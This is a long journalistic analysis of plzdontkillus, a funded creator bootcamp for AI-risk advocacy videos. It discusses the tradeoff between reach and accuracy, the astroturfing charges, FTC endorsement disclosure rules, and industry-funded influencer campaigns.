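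The make-up artist wins by five to one on Fernandez's measure of reach. But suppose that 1 in 500 of her viewers also comes away thinking that all the experts expect extinction. That is 4,000 people with a false belief, twice as many as now want the government to act. She could add that plenty of scientists disagree. This would take about three seconds, move her clip slightly back up the curve, and perhaps lose her some viewers who would have stayed for a starker claim. Whether she should add it depends on how many viewers she would lose, and Fernandez had no figures for that.

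He more or less accepted this, and said he was sure the organisers would get the balance wrong in one direction or the other. He also demanded, fairly, that his critics argue for a particular point on the curve. Someone who always wants more care, however many readers it loses, will end up at the top left with the forty readers.

The same demand applies to Fernandez, since someone who always wants more reach will end up at the opposite extreme. His main evidence that existing channels favoured care too heavily over reach was that their viewers were mostly technical men of about thirty. But that is evidence about who watches, which his graph doesn't show. A fashion creator could repeat one of Miles's arguments just as carefully to people who will never watch Miles. And if Aella was right that the experts' presentation was dreadful, they could improve it without losing accuracy. Much of what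 plzdontkillus hoped to gain didn't depend on less careful arguments, so Fernandez may have conceded more than he had to.

### The objections he answered

The objection to poor arguments is that sceptics will judge the case for AI risk by the typical argument they come across, not the best one. Fernandez granted that this is rational, because nobody has time to look up the best argument for every cause. If people have met ten good arguments about AI and the bootcamp adds ninety mediocre ones, the typical argument becomes mediocre.

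He replied that this made perfect sense but was galaxy-brained, and that it would be "kind of petty" to stop someone from telling the public about a mortal danger because they might do it imperfectly. This doesn't really answer the point that telling people badly could leave fewer of them convinced. He could have said instead that someone who has never heard any argument about AI risk has no good impression to spoil, so the harm would occur mostly among journalists, officials and others who had already heard better arguments and now saw the clips as well. That reply is good as long as the clips mostly reach newcomers.

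Another objection is that clips spread when they make people feel something, particularly anger. Choosing people who might go viral and having them post every day could therefore produce what rationalists call "soldiers", who defend a side, rather than "scouts", who try to find out what is true. On this view, a blogging fellowship might be better. Fernandez replied that he and Aella were selecting for scouts as well as for reach, and that selecting only for scouts was very unlikely to be right.

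That is correct, but it answers only the extreme version of the objection. It is also about whom the organisers let in, and the feed keeps rewarding anger after the creators arrive. A fair-minded creator whose angriest clip gets fifty times her usual views has an obvious reason to make another. Drew Spartz, whose flop became a hit after he put "murder" in its title, is an example of where this can lead. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that he has since moved from covering the AI industry towards stories, some of them about how AI could take over the world, and that he told the creators at Lighthaven such stories evoke "the most primal caveman emotion".

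Fernandez had a better answer to the complaint that people would rather listen to someone attractive. He thought it was "irredeemably dumb", and something to avoid, if a presenter's looks made an argument more convincing, but he mostly didn't mind if they only made people willing to watch. The same distinction applies equally well to jokes, music or fame.

It is harder to act on, because a presenter can't keep one effect without the other, and only experiments could show how large each is. Fernandez suggested that viewers could largely correct for good looks by inspecting the argument. They can do that with an hour-long interview, but a 15-second clip may not contain an argument.

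### What he would not accept

Fernandez agreed to give up some care, but he ruled out misleading an audience on purpose, even for a good cause. His response to honest mistakes depended on how easily the creator could have avoided them. If someone got a plain public fact wrong, he would correct them and expect that to be the end of it. If they had been negligent, he would tell them so, explain how they could have checked, and see whether they improved. He might repeat this a few times, but he would eventually disavow a creator who kept being negligent.

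Fernandez worried most about errors that are hard to pin down. A creator might have a subtly misleading picture of how machine learning works, or encourage viewers to despise opponents who argue in good faith. Fernandez might be sure the creator was wrong but unable to prove it to them, or might only have a sense that the audience was getting dumber. He planned to judge these cases one at a time and lean towards including people. He had "pretty much" zero tolerance for incitement to violence.

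These were his personal commitments, on top of the project's conduct policy. Disavowal is slow, and people who saw a mistake in a short video may never see the correction, so three patient conversations with a careless creator could leave three false clips in circulation. The organisers could have caught more errors by checking scripts in advance, but then they would have been editing videos that they wanted to be the fellows' own.

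A lot therefore depended on the organisers' judgement, and Fernandez said this was what reassured him. During the eight hours he kept returning to the project's website and its off-putting question about a cow, which put him at ease because they showed that Aella and her co-organiser were running the bootcamp as themselves, not as generic AI safety advocates. He called them both "edge-lords", people who enjoy being provocative, and thought this had the same source as their honesty. As an example, he described being able to take food out of a dumpster, smell and taste it, decide it is fine and eat it without shame. He also thought both would almost certainly start campaigning for faster AI development if someone convinced them that the world had become too cautious.

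A willingness to change sides is a safeguard, if they have it. Indifference to what other people think protects against believing things because one's friends do, but it can also mean ignoring other people's disgust when it is a useful warning. Fernandez admitted that the approach "runs into trouble on occasion". The leaders of the movements he cites as cautionary examples also trusted their own judgement. By his own standard, he needed a rule that would restrain him if he was wrong, such as a level of uncorrected errors at which the programme would stop. He offered to run the bootcamp once and see how it went, and said he was open to finding it not worth repeating.

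### Who was to blame

A ban on incitement could not satisfy people who thought the ideas themselves had led to the attack on Altman's home. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told the *San Francisco Standard* that some of the conversation about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and that voicing such ideas had consequences. Angelo (2026), in *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies 'need to do a much better job'*, also quotes him describing "doomers" as people with a "very, very negative and dark view of humanity". Lehane also scorned the opposite extreme, people who promise everyone a beach house and time to paint watercolours. But he spoke within days of the attack, and *The Philadelphia Inquirer* took him to be blaming the doomers for it.

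NonZero Newsletter reported that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, pointed to the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter against AI alarmism, read the suspect's Discord posts and concluded that rhetoric about existential risk had shaped "a long radicalization process".

AI safety advocates immediately condemned the attack on Sam Altman's home. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, called it "despicable and utterly indefensible" the same day in *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* that violence was both immoral and ineffective, and that nothing hurts a cause more.

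Mowshowitz's second point matters because of an old taunt that anyone who really believed AI could kill everyone would be bombing AI companies. The taunt assumes that bombing would help. *You can't trust violence*, an essay by an AI safety advocate on LessWrong, also discusses this taunt and distinguishes private attacks from a government using force to prevent everyone's death. It calls blaming people who raise awareness of a danger for what others do about it a "ridiculous double standard".

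Some journalists pointed out that AI executives had given much the same warnings as the doomers. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* recalled that Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He also signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire* described such warnings as partly a sales tactic. If talk of extinction is to blame for the attack, Altman bears some of the blame. His response to the attack was more measured than Lehane's. Within hours he wrote that fear and anxiety about AI were justified, while asking people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics", according to the Associated Press.

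A co-director of Kairos, an AI safety organisation, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that it was wrong to blame the AI safety community, but that people can misread arguments about such high stakes as a justification for extreme action. The co-director said preventing radicalisation therefore has to be "an active, ongoing effort".

This fits the evidence best. The document that police say they found suggests that fear of extinction influenced the suspect's choice of target. It doesn't show that he would have been peaceful without that fear, particularly if his lawyer is right about the psychosis. Most Americans are concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and almost none of them have attacked anyone over it.

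But the rarity of violence is less reassuring when the goal is to reach many more people. If one listener in fifty million turns violent, ten times as many listeners probably means ten times as many attacks, unless they also hear why violence is wrong and would not work. An eight-minute video has time to explain that, but a creator with fifteen seconds can say that a few named executives are about to kill everyone and stop there without breaking any rule against incitement.

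## Criticism of the campaign, and the charge of astroturfing

Marc Andreessen was one of the first people to attack plzdontkillus. He co-founded Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture-capital firm that has invested heavily in AI. Transformer reported that when applications opened in April 2026, he reposted the link and described "the inner party of AI doomerism" as "a Berkeley lifestyle grift fueled by unaccountable dark money". The Inner Party is the ruling elite in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

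Others in the industry were making similar criticisms. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, had blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' dislike of the technology, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Political groups with money from Meta, OpenAI and allies of President Trump accused doomers of holding back American progress and promoting rules that would favour Anthropic.

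The accusation about Anthropic has some basis. Some of the bootcamp's support came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor, Jaan Tallinn, was an early investor in Anthropic and might gain if regulation hurt the company's rivals. But a fellow who warned that AI could kill everyone was also warning people about Anthropic's products, so profit is an unlikely motive.

Andreessen used "dark money" more broadly than it is usually used. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), a report that argues for stricter election-finance rules, uses the term for groups that spend money on elections without disclosing its source. plzdontkillus was not spending money on elections, and it named its funders on its website. "Unaccountable" is fairer, since private donors mostly answer to themselves, though this is true of nearly all philanthropy. A "grift" means someone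 is taking money dishonestly, and Transformer quotes no evidence of that from Andreessen. He could have made more of MIRI's funding of a project run by its president's partner.

The project got wider attention about a month later, when Grimes promoted it in her TikTok with Aella. Grimes has called AI the "most dangerous thing that's ever going to happen", according to Consequence's *Grimes Calls AI “Bigger Than Jesus”*. Most of her fans had probably never heard of LessWrong. Gazetteer SF found commenters asking what the catch was, calling the bootcamp a cult, and sharing one question from the application form.

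### The question on the form

The form required applicants to say whether they would choose a dead cow or a live one if they had to have sex with it, and why. Small text underneath read, "We need to make sure you're ready for anything."

keltan told Transformer that the question let people "filter themselves out" so that they would not arrive and be shocked by the company. Fernandez said it was there to make clear that the project had no public relations or human resources department.

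keltan's reason makes some sense. People who are going to live together for a month should know roughly what the conversation will be like, and it is much better to find out from a form in April than in a shared house in July. But the organisers could have told applicants that the house would be crude and sexually frank without making them answer a question about it. The question also probably removed more people than it needed to. Some applicants would have been fine with the joke but seen it as a warning about how strangers with power over them meant to behave. A house full of young people could use a few residents who notice that sort of thing.

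Fernandez's reason is harder to defend. An organisation without a public relations department mainly risks its own reputation, but one without a human resources department puts its participants at risk, because that is where they would normally take a complaint. Although the project had a conduct policy, applicants would not have learned much about it from the form's joke about a cow.

Fernandez said that "a lot of people" who were also concerned about existential risk, but whose tastes differed from Aella's, had begged the organisers to remove the question. They presumably expected it to make the cause look ridiculous or sinister. The reaction in May suggests that their concern was reasonable, since Gazetteer SF put the cow in its headline and reported that the question was often at the centre of the accusations. But a more ordinary form might have got no headline, and nobody has published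 figures on how many people applied because of the controversy or closed the page because of the question.

According to Transformer, the organisers also kept the question partly because they wanted fellows who shared some of their taste for provocation. This worked against their aim of reaching people outside their usual circle. A fashion creator and a programmer have different audiences, but if both enjoyed the question, they may have more in common with each other than with most TikTok viewers. Creators with religious or family audiences were probably the most likely to leave, and AI safety groups had few other ways to reach those viewers.

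### Suspicion of the offer, the leaders and the community

One commenter, the founder of a one-person AI company, wrote, "What's the catch? Free usually has strings attached." Several others found it odd that the bootcamp was free and also paid a $2,000 stipend. The funders did want something in return, but the organisers had been open about wanting daily videos and, in time, more talk of AI risk. The stipend was also less generous than it looked, at about $65 a day for someone giving up a month of other work.

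Some people went further and called the project a sex trafficking scheme. Gazetteer SF reported no evidence for this, and attributed some of the accusations to trolls who disliked Aella for writing openly about sex. The suspicion is understandable, because a stranger who offers young people free housing, cash and introductions to celebrities, and asks them a sexual question first, resembles what parents and schools warn about. The organisers had published their names, the place, the dates and the terms, which traffickers would be unlikely to do, but someone who had only seen a screenshot of the form would not know that.

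Critics had more grounds for calling the bootcamp a cult. Participants lived with charismatic hosts who believed that the world might soon end. These are some of the conditions in which people adopt their hosts' views, and Fernandez himself worried about indoctrinating participants. But cults usually try to isolate members from outsiders and make it hard to leave. plzdontkillus lasted 31 days, expelled participants who failed to address the public every day, and did not require them to profess any belief.

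Other critics distrusted the rationalist community because of its record. Online, some cited past allegations of sexual abuse in rationalist circles and advised people not to spend a month there. The bootcamp had not yet started, and the allegations could not show what would happen at it, but they were a good reason to ask who would handle complaints.

Gazetteer SF objected to Aella's public conduct, including her support for a demonstration in defence of billionaires and polls she had posted, which it called eugenicist. It also called Lighthaven an "eyebrow-raising" choice of venue. It said the venue's owner, the rationalist nonprofit Center for Applied Rationality, had been ordered in 2024 to pay back $1 million used to buy the property. The money had come from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022 after its founder's fraud.

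The FTX money is evidence of how the community once raised funds, but it has little bearing on whether a fellow would be safe or free to disagree. Aella's polls matter more because the project depended so much on her. Its success also depended partly on viewers trusting the fellows, and someone who finds her views repellent may distrust a fellow's video after learning she was involved.

### Was it astroturfing?

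Astroturfing means presenting an organised and funded campaign as a spontaneous movement of ordinary people. The word comes from AstroTurf, a brand of artificial grass.

The charge of astroturfing holds only if someone organised and paid for the videos and the audience had reason to think that nobody did. The first condition is obviously true of plzdontkillus, but whether the second is true depends on the audience.

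People running a secret campaign do not usually disclose as much as this project did. Its website named funders and mentors and gave the stipend, prizes and posting rule. Fernandez had stated the aims openly in an essay, as had Aella in a newspaper interview, and Scott Alexander had even joked to his readers about a conspiracy.

But someone who saw only one clip had no reason to look up a bootcamp they had never heard of. A woman watching make-up videos, for example, could come across an unfamiliar creator who says while blending her foundation that AI companies might kill everyone. The viewer would see a username, a caption and a face, and would probably assume that the creator brought up AI because it was on her mind.

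It may well have been on her mind, but she was also living rent-free as the guest of people who wanted more videos like that one. A viewer might want to know this before deciding how much weight to give her opinion. The organisers' announced rules covered length, deadlines, accuracy and cruelty, but did not require creators to tell viewers about the programme. The conduct policy may have included such a rule, but Fernandez declined to give it to Transformer. The Future of Life Institute publicly requires the creators it funds to disclose its support.

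When Transformer put the charge to fellows and organisers, most of them shrugged. "That does fit the technical definition. Like, sure," said Camden, a fellow. Another fellow, Wyn, argued that artists have always needed resources, and that before people could publish videos from their phones, everyone who became famous had a company behind them. In his view, people succeed because audiences connect with them, whether or not they started with money. Transformer gave the example of Geese, an indie band that listeners called a "psyop", slang for a covert attempt to manipulate opinion, after a digital marketing company helped it go viral.

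Wyn's reply is a good defence of paying artists, but it doesn't address the complaint about opinions. A listener can tell whether she likes a Geese song without knowing who promoted it, but she can't tell from a clip whether AI is likely to kill her, so she has to rely partly on who is speaking and why. If five creators she likes all raise the subject in one week, she may reasonably conclude that people everywhere are starting to worry, but she would find this less convincing if she learned that all five were living together.

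The organisers' better defence was that they paid for a video a day and let the fellows choose the content. Fernandez told Transformer that he would encourage anyone who wanted to argue against taking existential risk seriously. Transformer's reporter watched hundreds of the videos and never saw one that did. The fellows were not necessarily pretending to agree. Some already agreed with the organisers, others may have been persuaded during the month, and a sceptical fellow could have posted about something else. Even so, the freedom to disagree had no apparent effect on what viewers saw.

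The charge therefore fits some of the videos much better than it fits the project as a whole. A fellow who warned about AI in July without mentioning the programme misled her viewers about her independence, even if she meant every word, while one who posted a joke about her ex-boyfriend misled nobody. The hardest case is a creator who goes home, keeps thinking about AI, and raises it in December because she has come to believe it matters, which is the outcome the organisers most wanted. Someone paid for the month in which she changed her mind, but the opinion is now hers, much as a graduate's opinions are her own even if she had a scholarship.

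### What American law requires

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices deceptive advertising, publishes guides to how the law applies to people who recommend things. The current version dates from July 2023, according to the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations' *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023). The main rule for creators is that they must disclose "clearly and conspicuously" any "material connection" to the seller of the advertised product that their audience would not reasonably expect. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Disclosure of material connections* (2025), a connection is material if it could affect how much weight people give to the endorsement. A payment counts, and a family or personal relationship can too.

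The FTC can investigate advertisers who ignore the guides and sue them for unfair or deceptive practices, although the guides are not regulations. It can also act against individual creators, such as one who keeps leaving out required disclosures after a warning. According to the FTC, the issue has always been whether the audience understands the reviewer's relationship to the company. If people already understand it, the reviewer does not have to disclose it.

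A free place to stay can be a material connection. Gordon Law's *New FTC Endorsement Guidelines*, a law firm's summary, gives the example of a travel influencer who stays in a hotel free in exchange for promoting it. Each of her posts about the hotel needs its own disclosure, because someone may see only one of them. People may likewise see only one of a creator's clips in a TikTok feed.

A fellow's month at Lighthaven is fairly similar to a travel influencer's hotel stay, except that the influencer recommends the hotel, while a creator who says that superintelligence might kill everyone isn't recommending anything her funders sell. The FTC has used a broad definition of "product", which in the text reproduced by GlobalSpec includes "any product, service, company or industry", so a paid video praising the AI industry might count as endorsing a product. It would be a stretch to treat a warning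 about the same industry as an endorsement of something for sale.

Election law does not fill the gap. *FEC Disclosure for Political & Advocacy Content*, guidance from the influencer agency Currant Social, says the FTC's disclosure requirements apply only to commerce. Political speech comes under the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which Currant Social says has no disclosure requirements for content creators. It tells creators they can decide whether and how to disclose a paid political partnership, but adds that organisations should never pressure them to keep quiet. This is a practitioner's reading, not a legal ruling, but the gap it describes is real. A creator who recommends a lipstick she got for free has to tell her viewers it was a gift, but she may not have to tell them if she is paid $5,000 to talk about AI policy.

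For a plzdontkillus fellow, the answer would mostly depend on the video:

| What the fellow posts in July | Would US rules probably require disclosure? |
|---|---|
| A joke or a make-up tutorial with no link to the funders | No, since she is endorsing nothing of theirs |
| A warning that AI could kill everyone | Probably not, since this is advocacy and there is no product |
| A request that viewers call Congress about AI | Probably not, on Currant Social's reading |
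| Praise for the bootcamp and a suggestion to apply next time | Quite possibly, since she is recommending a programme that houses and pays her |
| A recommendation to buy *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Quite possibly, since the authors' institute helped to pay for her stay |

The fellow's freedom to choose her subject is only a limited defense under these rules. It shows that nobody bought a particular opinion from her, but disclosure under the guides depends on whether the connection might change how viewers judge an endorsement. The hotel influencer may sincerely love the hotel, but she still has to say that she stayed there for free.

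The FTC's test is sensible for fellows to follow even where the law does not apply. The test is whether a viewer would understand the relationship and, if not, whether knowing about it would change how she took the video. With a clip about extinction, she probably would not understand the relationship, and knowing about it probably would change how she took the clip. A line in the caption saying that the creator was spending July at an AI safety bootcamp would have solved most of the problem. It might have lost some views from people who swipe past anything that looks sponsored, but the information matters to those people.

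### How the industry reaches creators

Andreessen's firm, a16z, had its own programme for creators. The New Media Fellowship began in January 2026 as an eight-week course for people who shape "how technology narratives move through culture", as a16z's *New Media Fellowship* (2026) put it. Fellows got workshops, dinners in San Francisco, and talks from speakers including Andreessen, and some might work on a launch at a company the firm had invested in. a16z picked 65 people from more than 2,000 applicants and wrote that the "cultural power this elite cohort holds is immense".

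A second group of 65 took part from 20 April to 12 June. Transformer wrote that Andreessen posted about plzdontkillus a couple of weeks after the fellowship had ended, but given these dates, he probably posted between the two groups, shortly before the second began.

The New Media Fellowship is a weak example of astroturfing, although both programmes gathered about 60 people with a talent for getting attention and introduced them to the sponsor's friends and ideas. The fellowship's terms mention no stipend or daily quota. Many of its fellows already worked openly for technology companies such as OpenAI, Google and Apple, and a16z presented the fellowship largely as a route to jobs with its companies. People who follow a Google employee for news about AI already know roughly what his interests are.

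The firm's Epigraph fellowship recruits people more like those at plzdontkillus. Andreessen Horowitz ran it with MACRO, a media company, from April to the summer of 2026, and a16z's *A Creator Fellowship at the Inflection of Culture & Technology* lists seven fellows, who are storytellers rather than technology workers. a16z's *The Epigraph* promises cash to those who complete the programme, along with access to tools from AI companies including ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices. A fellow who praised one of those tools would be endorsing a product, so the FTC's guides would apply much more clearly than they do to a warning about extinction.

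Neither fellowship pays people to deliver a political message, but Build American AI reportedly tried to. The group is an offshoot of Leading the Future, a political committee that supports candidates friendly to the AI industry. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported that, as a nonprofit, the group does not have to disclose its donors. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes Taylor Lorenz's reporting in *Wired* that marketing agencies were offering influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video spreading the group's message that China's technological rise is a threat. A plzdontkillus stipend works out to about $65 a video, and it did not come with a script.

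The largest set of apparent payments came to light in November 2026, when Model Republic published *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* Model Republic is an outlet of the Midas Project, a watchdog critical of AI companies. Its investigation found more than 80 influencers on X who had probably been paid to promote largely pro-industry articles over more than a year. Some articles attacked "AI doomers", while others defended sales of Nvidia's chips to China or called Anthropic and OpenAI "woke". Only three took a cautious line on AI. Most of the influencers' posts did not mention sponsorship, though one was labelled as an advertisement and named Build American AI.

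The evidence comes from the links, which sent readers through a tracking address carrying a code for the influencer and the campaign before opening the article. Many also carried tags naming Urban Legend, an influencer marketing company that promises in its terms to pay creators for clicks, sign-ups and similar actions. Model Republic found at least two dozen AI-related campaigns of this kind. Urban Legend declined to comment.

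This is good evidence that a company was organising the posts and probably paying for them, but it doesn't show who the clients were. Nvidia benefited from several campaigns, but that doesn't prove it paid for any. If the account is right, these campaigns are a much clearer case of astroturfing than plzdontkillus, because the influencers were paid for sending people to a chosen article, readers mostly had no sign of this, and even an investigator looking for the sponsor could not always find one.

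Andreessen's phrase also describes his own giving better than it describes the bootcamp's budget. Campaign Legal Center found that a small group of AI companies and executives, including Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz, have together given more than $180 million to political committees and dark money groups before the 2026 midterm elections. The safety side has similar groups, such as Public First, which supports candidates who favour regulation. It does not have to name its donors either, although Anthropic's $20 million contribution is public knowledge, as Pixel Envy notes.

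His criticism of plzdontkillus may still be right, since a campaign can mislead people even if its opponents do worse. Merve Hickok, who runs the Center for AI & Digital Policy, a nonprofit that promotes fairness and accountability in AI, told the Washington Post that the large sums of money going to both camps had polarised the field. She said policymakers now treated AI safety as something to embrace or resist, at a time when the technology's effects on civil rights needed more attention.

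### CJ the X's complaint

Transformer called astroturfing a "red herring" and said the project's bigger weakness was its lack of a political message. Transformer has some stake in such projects, because its publisher runs a fellowship that trains journalists to cover AI. But CJ the X, a mentor at the bootcamp, made much the same complaint.

CJ argued that people get angry about AI for moral reasons, and that the organisers offered none. Someone on the left might say that billionaires are evil, and someone on the right might say that AI weakens traditional family values. Aella and Fernandez are libertarians who mostly want the government to leave people alone, except on AI development. "They're so obscenely permissive of everything," CJ said, until everyone dies "in a science fiction catastrophe". CJ suspected that a campaign like this could only reach people who already agreed with its founders.

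Seismic's research gives this some support, since Americans found messages about jobs and children more compelling than messages about extinction. But a message with a villain carries risks that CJ's argument leaves out. Billionaires who build AI are easy to cast as villains, and people can find several of their home addresses, so such messages could encourage attacks on them. Fernandez had nearly abandoned the project after someone attacked Sam Altman's home, and he regarded contempt for good-faith opponents as one of the errors to watch for.

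CJ said the organisers needed to be "losing control of the narrative" and letting people with other complaints about AI take over. This would also have weakened the charge of astroturfing, because a creator who regularly contradicts the organisers is hard to mistake for their mouthpiece. CJ was "not convinced that they're willing to let go of being right". Fernandez had offered to tolerate considerable disagreement, but he had also promised to disavow creators who were repeatedly careless with facts, and a movement he no longer controlled would probably include some.

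## July 2026: the month at Lighthaven

Transformer published the fullest account of the bootcamp. Its reporter visited Lighthaven at least twice in July and questioned more than a dozen fellows. The article lists the Tarbell Fellowship, a journalism program that Transformer's publisher runs, among earlier attempts by people worried about AI to inform the public.

### Who came

A few of the nearly 60 fellows already had large audiences, but many were beginners. Avalon Warren had more than 1.3 million followers across Instagram and TikTok, mostly for videos about hair, make-up and fashion. A 19-year-old law student from Chile had gained nearly 100,000 followers in three years with carefully researched science videos in Spanish. Avisha NessAiver, a science communicator, was experienced enough that the reporter thought he could have passed for a mentor. Other fellows included an opera singer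 from Philadelphia called Becca, a former journalist, and a techno-optimist who filmed herself acting out the odd verbs, such as "flummoxing", that Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code displays while it works.

The bootcamp included first-timers, whereas the Frame Fellowship had been for experienced creators, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. The reporter, who knew Lighthaven as a place with few women, was surrounded by them this time. Fernandez had said he wanted a younger, more female and more artistic group than the one that usually talks about AI risk, and he seems to have got one.

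Some participants already knew the subject, though. Wyn, who had a background in theatre and video editing, had learned of the standard AI safety reading from a brother on the edge of the rationalist community. Tyler Alterman had been a professional effective altruist. A handful of others came from the rationalist and effective altruist movements and disliked short-form video but made it because they were worried about extinction.

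One fellow, cguth7, was campaigning before the bootcamp opened. On a web page, cguth7 described plans to travel 2,000 miles from Chicago to Berkeley by bicycle and train, filming on the way and asking farmers, railway workers and casino dealers to complete the sentence "In 10 years, AI will ______." On the same page, cguth7 recommended PauseAI, ControlAI and Torchbearer, a group that lobbies for AI safety laws, but was not very confident that any of them had the answer.

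Aella and Fernandez chose nearly all of these fellows themselves, using a form that asked for their take on AI and what they would like to make, and included the question about the cow. The reporter looked for what the fellows had in common and settled on openness, since all of them were willing to drop everything, live with strangers for a month and look silly in public. Another possible answer was that the organisers and the fellows thought each other were cool.

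### What a day required

The published rules required little of fellows beyond posting one clip before midnight. On the reporter's first visit, people were squinting at laptops around a fire pit, one woman was making a time lapse of visitors eating a days-old wedding cake, and another was about to start a 24-hour livestream. Wyn said every night was a sleepover because nobody wanted to go to bed. A creator who lives with dozens of others can easily find someone to act in a clip, hold the phone or say whether a joke is funny.

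Inkhaven, Lighthaven's blogging bootcamp, had enforced a similar threat of expulsion against residents who did not publish 500 words a day. In *Opinionated advice on doing Inkhaven*, henryaj recalls that a resident who submitted at 12:02 was thrown out and got back in only after the others had put him in stocks and held a mock trial. Another missed a post and left that night, though partly by his own choice.

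Entertainers and AI safety experts visited as mentors during the month, and they did not all give the same advice. One visitor was Luc Brinkman, the founder of Lens Academy, which runs courses on AI safety. He told fellows that views were the wrong goal. He said a creator's effect is the number of views multiplied by the effect of each view, and that a view has no effect unless the viewer eventually does something, such as voting differently, donating, joining a protest or taking a course (he suggested his own, among others). He wanted creators to count how many people clicked on a useful link each month. He advised those who already had a following to introduce the subject slowly, and said they would certainly lose some followers but shouldn't treat the loss as a failure.

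That is sensible advice for someone who has decided to campaign, but the organisers were telling the same people to be silly and post about whatever they liked.

### Three aims

The mixed advice makes more sense given that the organisers wanted three things from the month, and the three call for different behaviour.

The most immediate aim was to get more and better videos about AI risk. In the spring, Fernandez, writing as ratorthodox, had called this the fellowship's "explicit goal". Wyn described the gap much as Aella had. He said people were hungry to hear what was going to happen with AI, but the people who knew weren't "goofy and engaging". He compared many of them to Mark Zuckerberg, whom people distrust because "he talks like a robot".

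Warren comes closest to the next aim, which was for creators to talk to loyal audiences about AI because they want to. Around the end of the bootcamp, she posted to followers who had come for hair and make-up about a security breach involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Alterman warned about how this could go wrong. He said that many effective altruists put people off by burying their personalities under a cause until they became a "cause zombie", and that he had done it to himself.

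The longest-term aim was to build a network of well-known people whom AI safety groups could call on later. Fernandez said one celebrity would attract other people, just as he would accept an invitation to have a drink with Ariana Grande. keltan said connections with large creators would be valuable to the organisers apart from any AI content those creators made, particularly if plzdontkillus had helped them "emerge into the world".

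The second and third aims conflict a little. Warren's followers will listen to her about AI because they think she says what she believes. If an organiser asks her for a video in a crisis and she makes it as a favour, she is using up that trust on somebody else's behalf. The organisers could reply that they would only ask people who agreed with them anyway, but then it matters a great deal how the fellows came to agree.

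### Why nobody argued the other side

None of the hundreds of July videos that the reporter watched argued against taking extinction seriously, although Fernandez said he would have encouraged it.

The reporter could easily have missed a couple of sceptical videos, but they can't have been common. Suppose the fellows posted 1,800 clips and the reporter watched 300 of them, picked at random. If three of the 1,800 argued that the danger was overblown, the chance of missing all three would be about 58%. If 20 did, the chance of missing them all would be about 3%.

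It was probably rarer than it would have been among 60 creators chosen at random. Hank Green took ControlAI's money and still voiced his doubts about extinction, but he had a career of his own and went home after the recording.

Selection alone could explain nearly all of this. Someone who thinks talk of extinction is nonsense is unlikely to spend half an hour applying to a programme called Plz Don't Kill Us, and much less likely to give up July for it. The organisers did choose an ideologically diverse group, but people can disagree about taxes, religion and the pace of technology and still all think that AI might kill them. Even people enthusiastic about technology can think so. At a protest that month, Transformer saw many posters made at the bootcamp, including one that read "WE WANT OUR GLORIOUS TRANSHUMANIST FUTURE BACK". The slogan is for people who hope technology will transform human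 life but fear that AI will end it first.

Admiration for the hosts is harder to rule out, and Fernandez raised it before the reporter could. Nearly every fellow interviewed had applied because of Aella, so they arrived wanting her good opinion. Some also had practical reasons to want it. Afterwards, keltan said the month's main achievement was finding valuable people who had gone unnoticed and "getting them working on the most important problem". Calling that problem imaginary would not have helped a fellow who hoped for that sort of work. The other fellows may have mattered even more than the hosts. A fellow who made a clip mocking fear of extinction would have been mocking people she saw at breakfast, some of whom had given up their summer because of that fear.

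The fellows had a month to question people who had thought about AI for years, far more than most of the public ever gets, and some may simply have found the arguments good. But the announced mentors included no prominent sceptic, so a newcomer would have heard the case for alarm from its best advocates and the case against it mainly from other newcomers, or from believers summarising it. Fellows persuaded this way would have been sincere, but they might have reached a different view if they had also spent an evening with a good opponent.

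Selection probably explains most of the result, because it could have produced the same result even if nobody changed their mind all month. Persuasion and admiration are more likely to explain why people like Warren, who had not been talking about AI, started to. But her change of subject doesn't show that her beliefs changed, since she may have been worried for years and never thought her followers would want to hear about it.

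Every fellow answered a question about AI on the application form, so the organisers could learn more by asking it again, anonymously, at Christmas. If the answers match the forms, the bootcamp mostly gathered people who already agreed. If opinions changed and stayed changed once the fellows were back among their old friends, that would suggest they were persuaded. If opinions changed and then drifted back, the cause was more likely the company of the other people at the bootcamp. The forms are an imperfect baseline, because applicants may have written what they thought Aella wanted to read.

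Fernandez's invitation to dissent seems to have been sincere, but it was weak because it left a 20-year-old creator to start the argument against her hosts. Inviting a well-known critic to Lighthaven for two days, or giving one of the daily prizes to the best video against the extinction argument, would have taken little effort and made disagreement look normal.

### A campaign without an opponent

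CJ the X complained that a campaign with no moral argument could reach only people who already agreed with it. The organisers had left out a moral argument on purpose. They picked fellows with a range of ideologies partly to avoid a message that might polarise people, and they had a decent reason to worry about that. YouGov's polling already showed liberals growing more worried about AI ending humanity while conservatives' views hardly changed. A campaign that blamed billionaires would probably widen this gap, and one that blamed the decline of the family would lose the liberals. Any law or treaty strong enough to slow AI development would have to survive changes of government, which is difficult if only one party supports it.

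Becca's experience suggests that avoiding party politics is not enough to make the message appealing. Her friends have no interest in AI and feel what she called an "automatic ick" when it comes up. She felt it herself at the protest where fellows' posters appeared. "This makes us very dunkable," she said, meaning easy to mock. Transformer argued that such people mostly resent Silicon Valley pushing into their lives without asking, and that they see the rationalists as part of Silicon Valley. A slogan about a glorious transhumanist future will do little to correct that impression.

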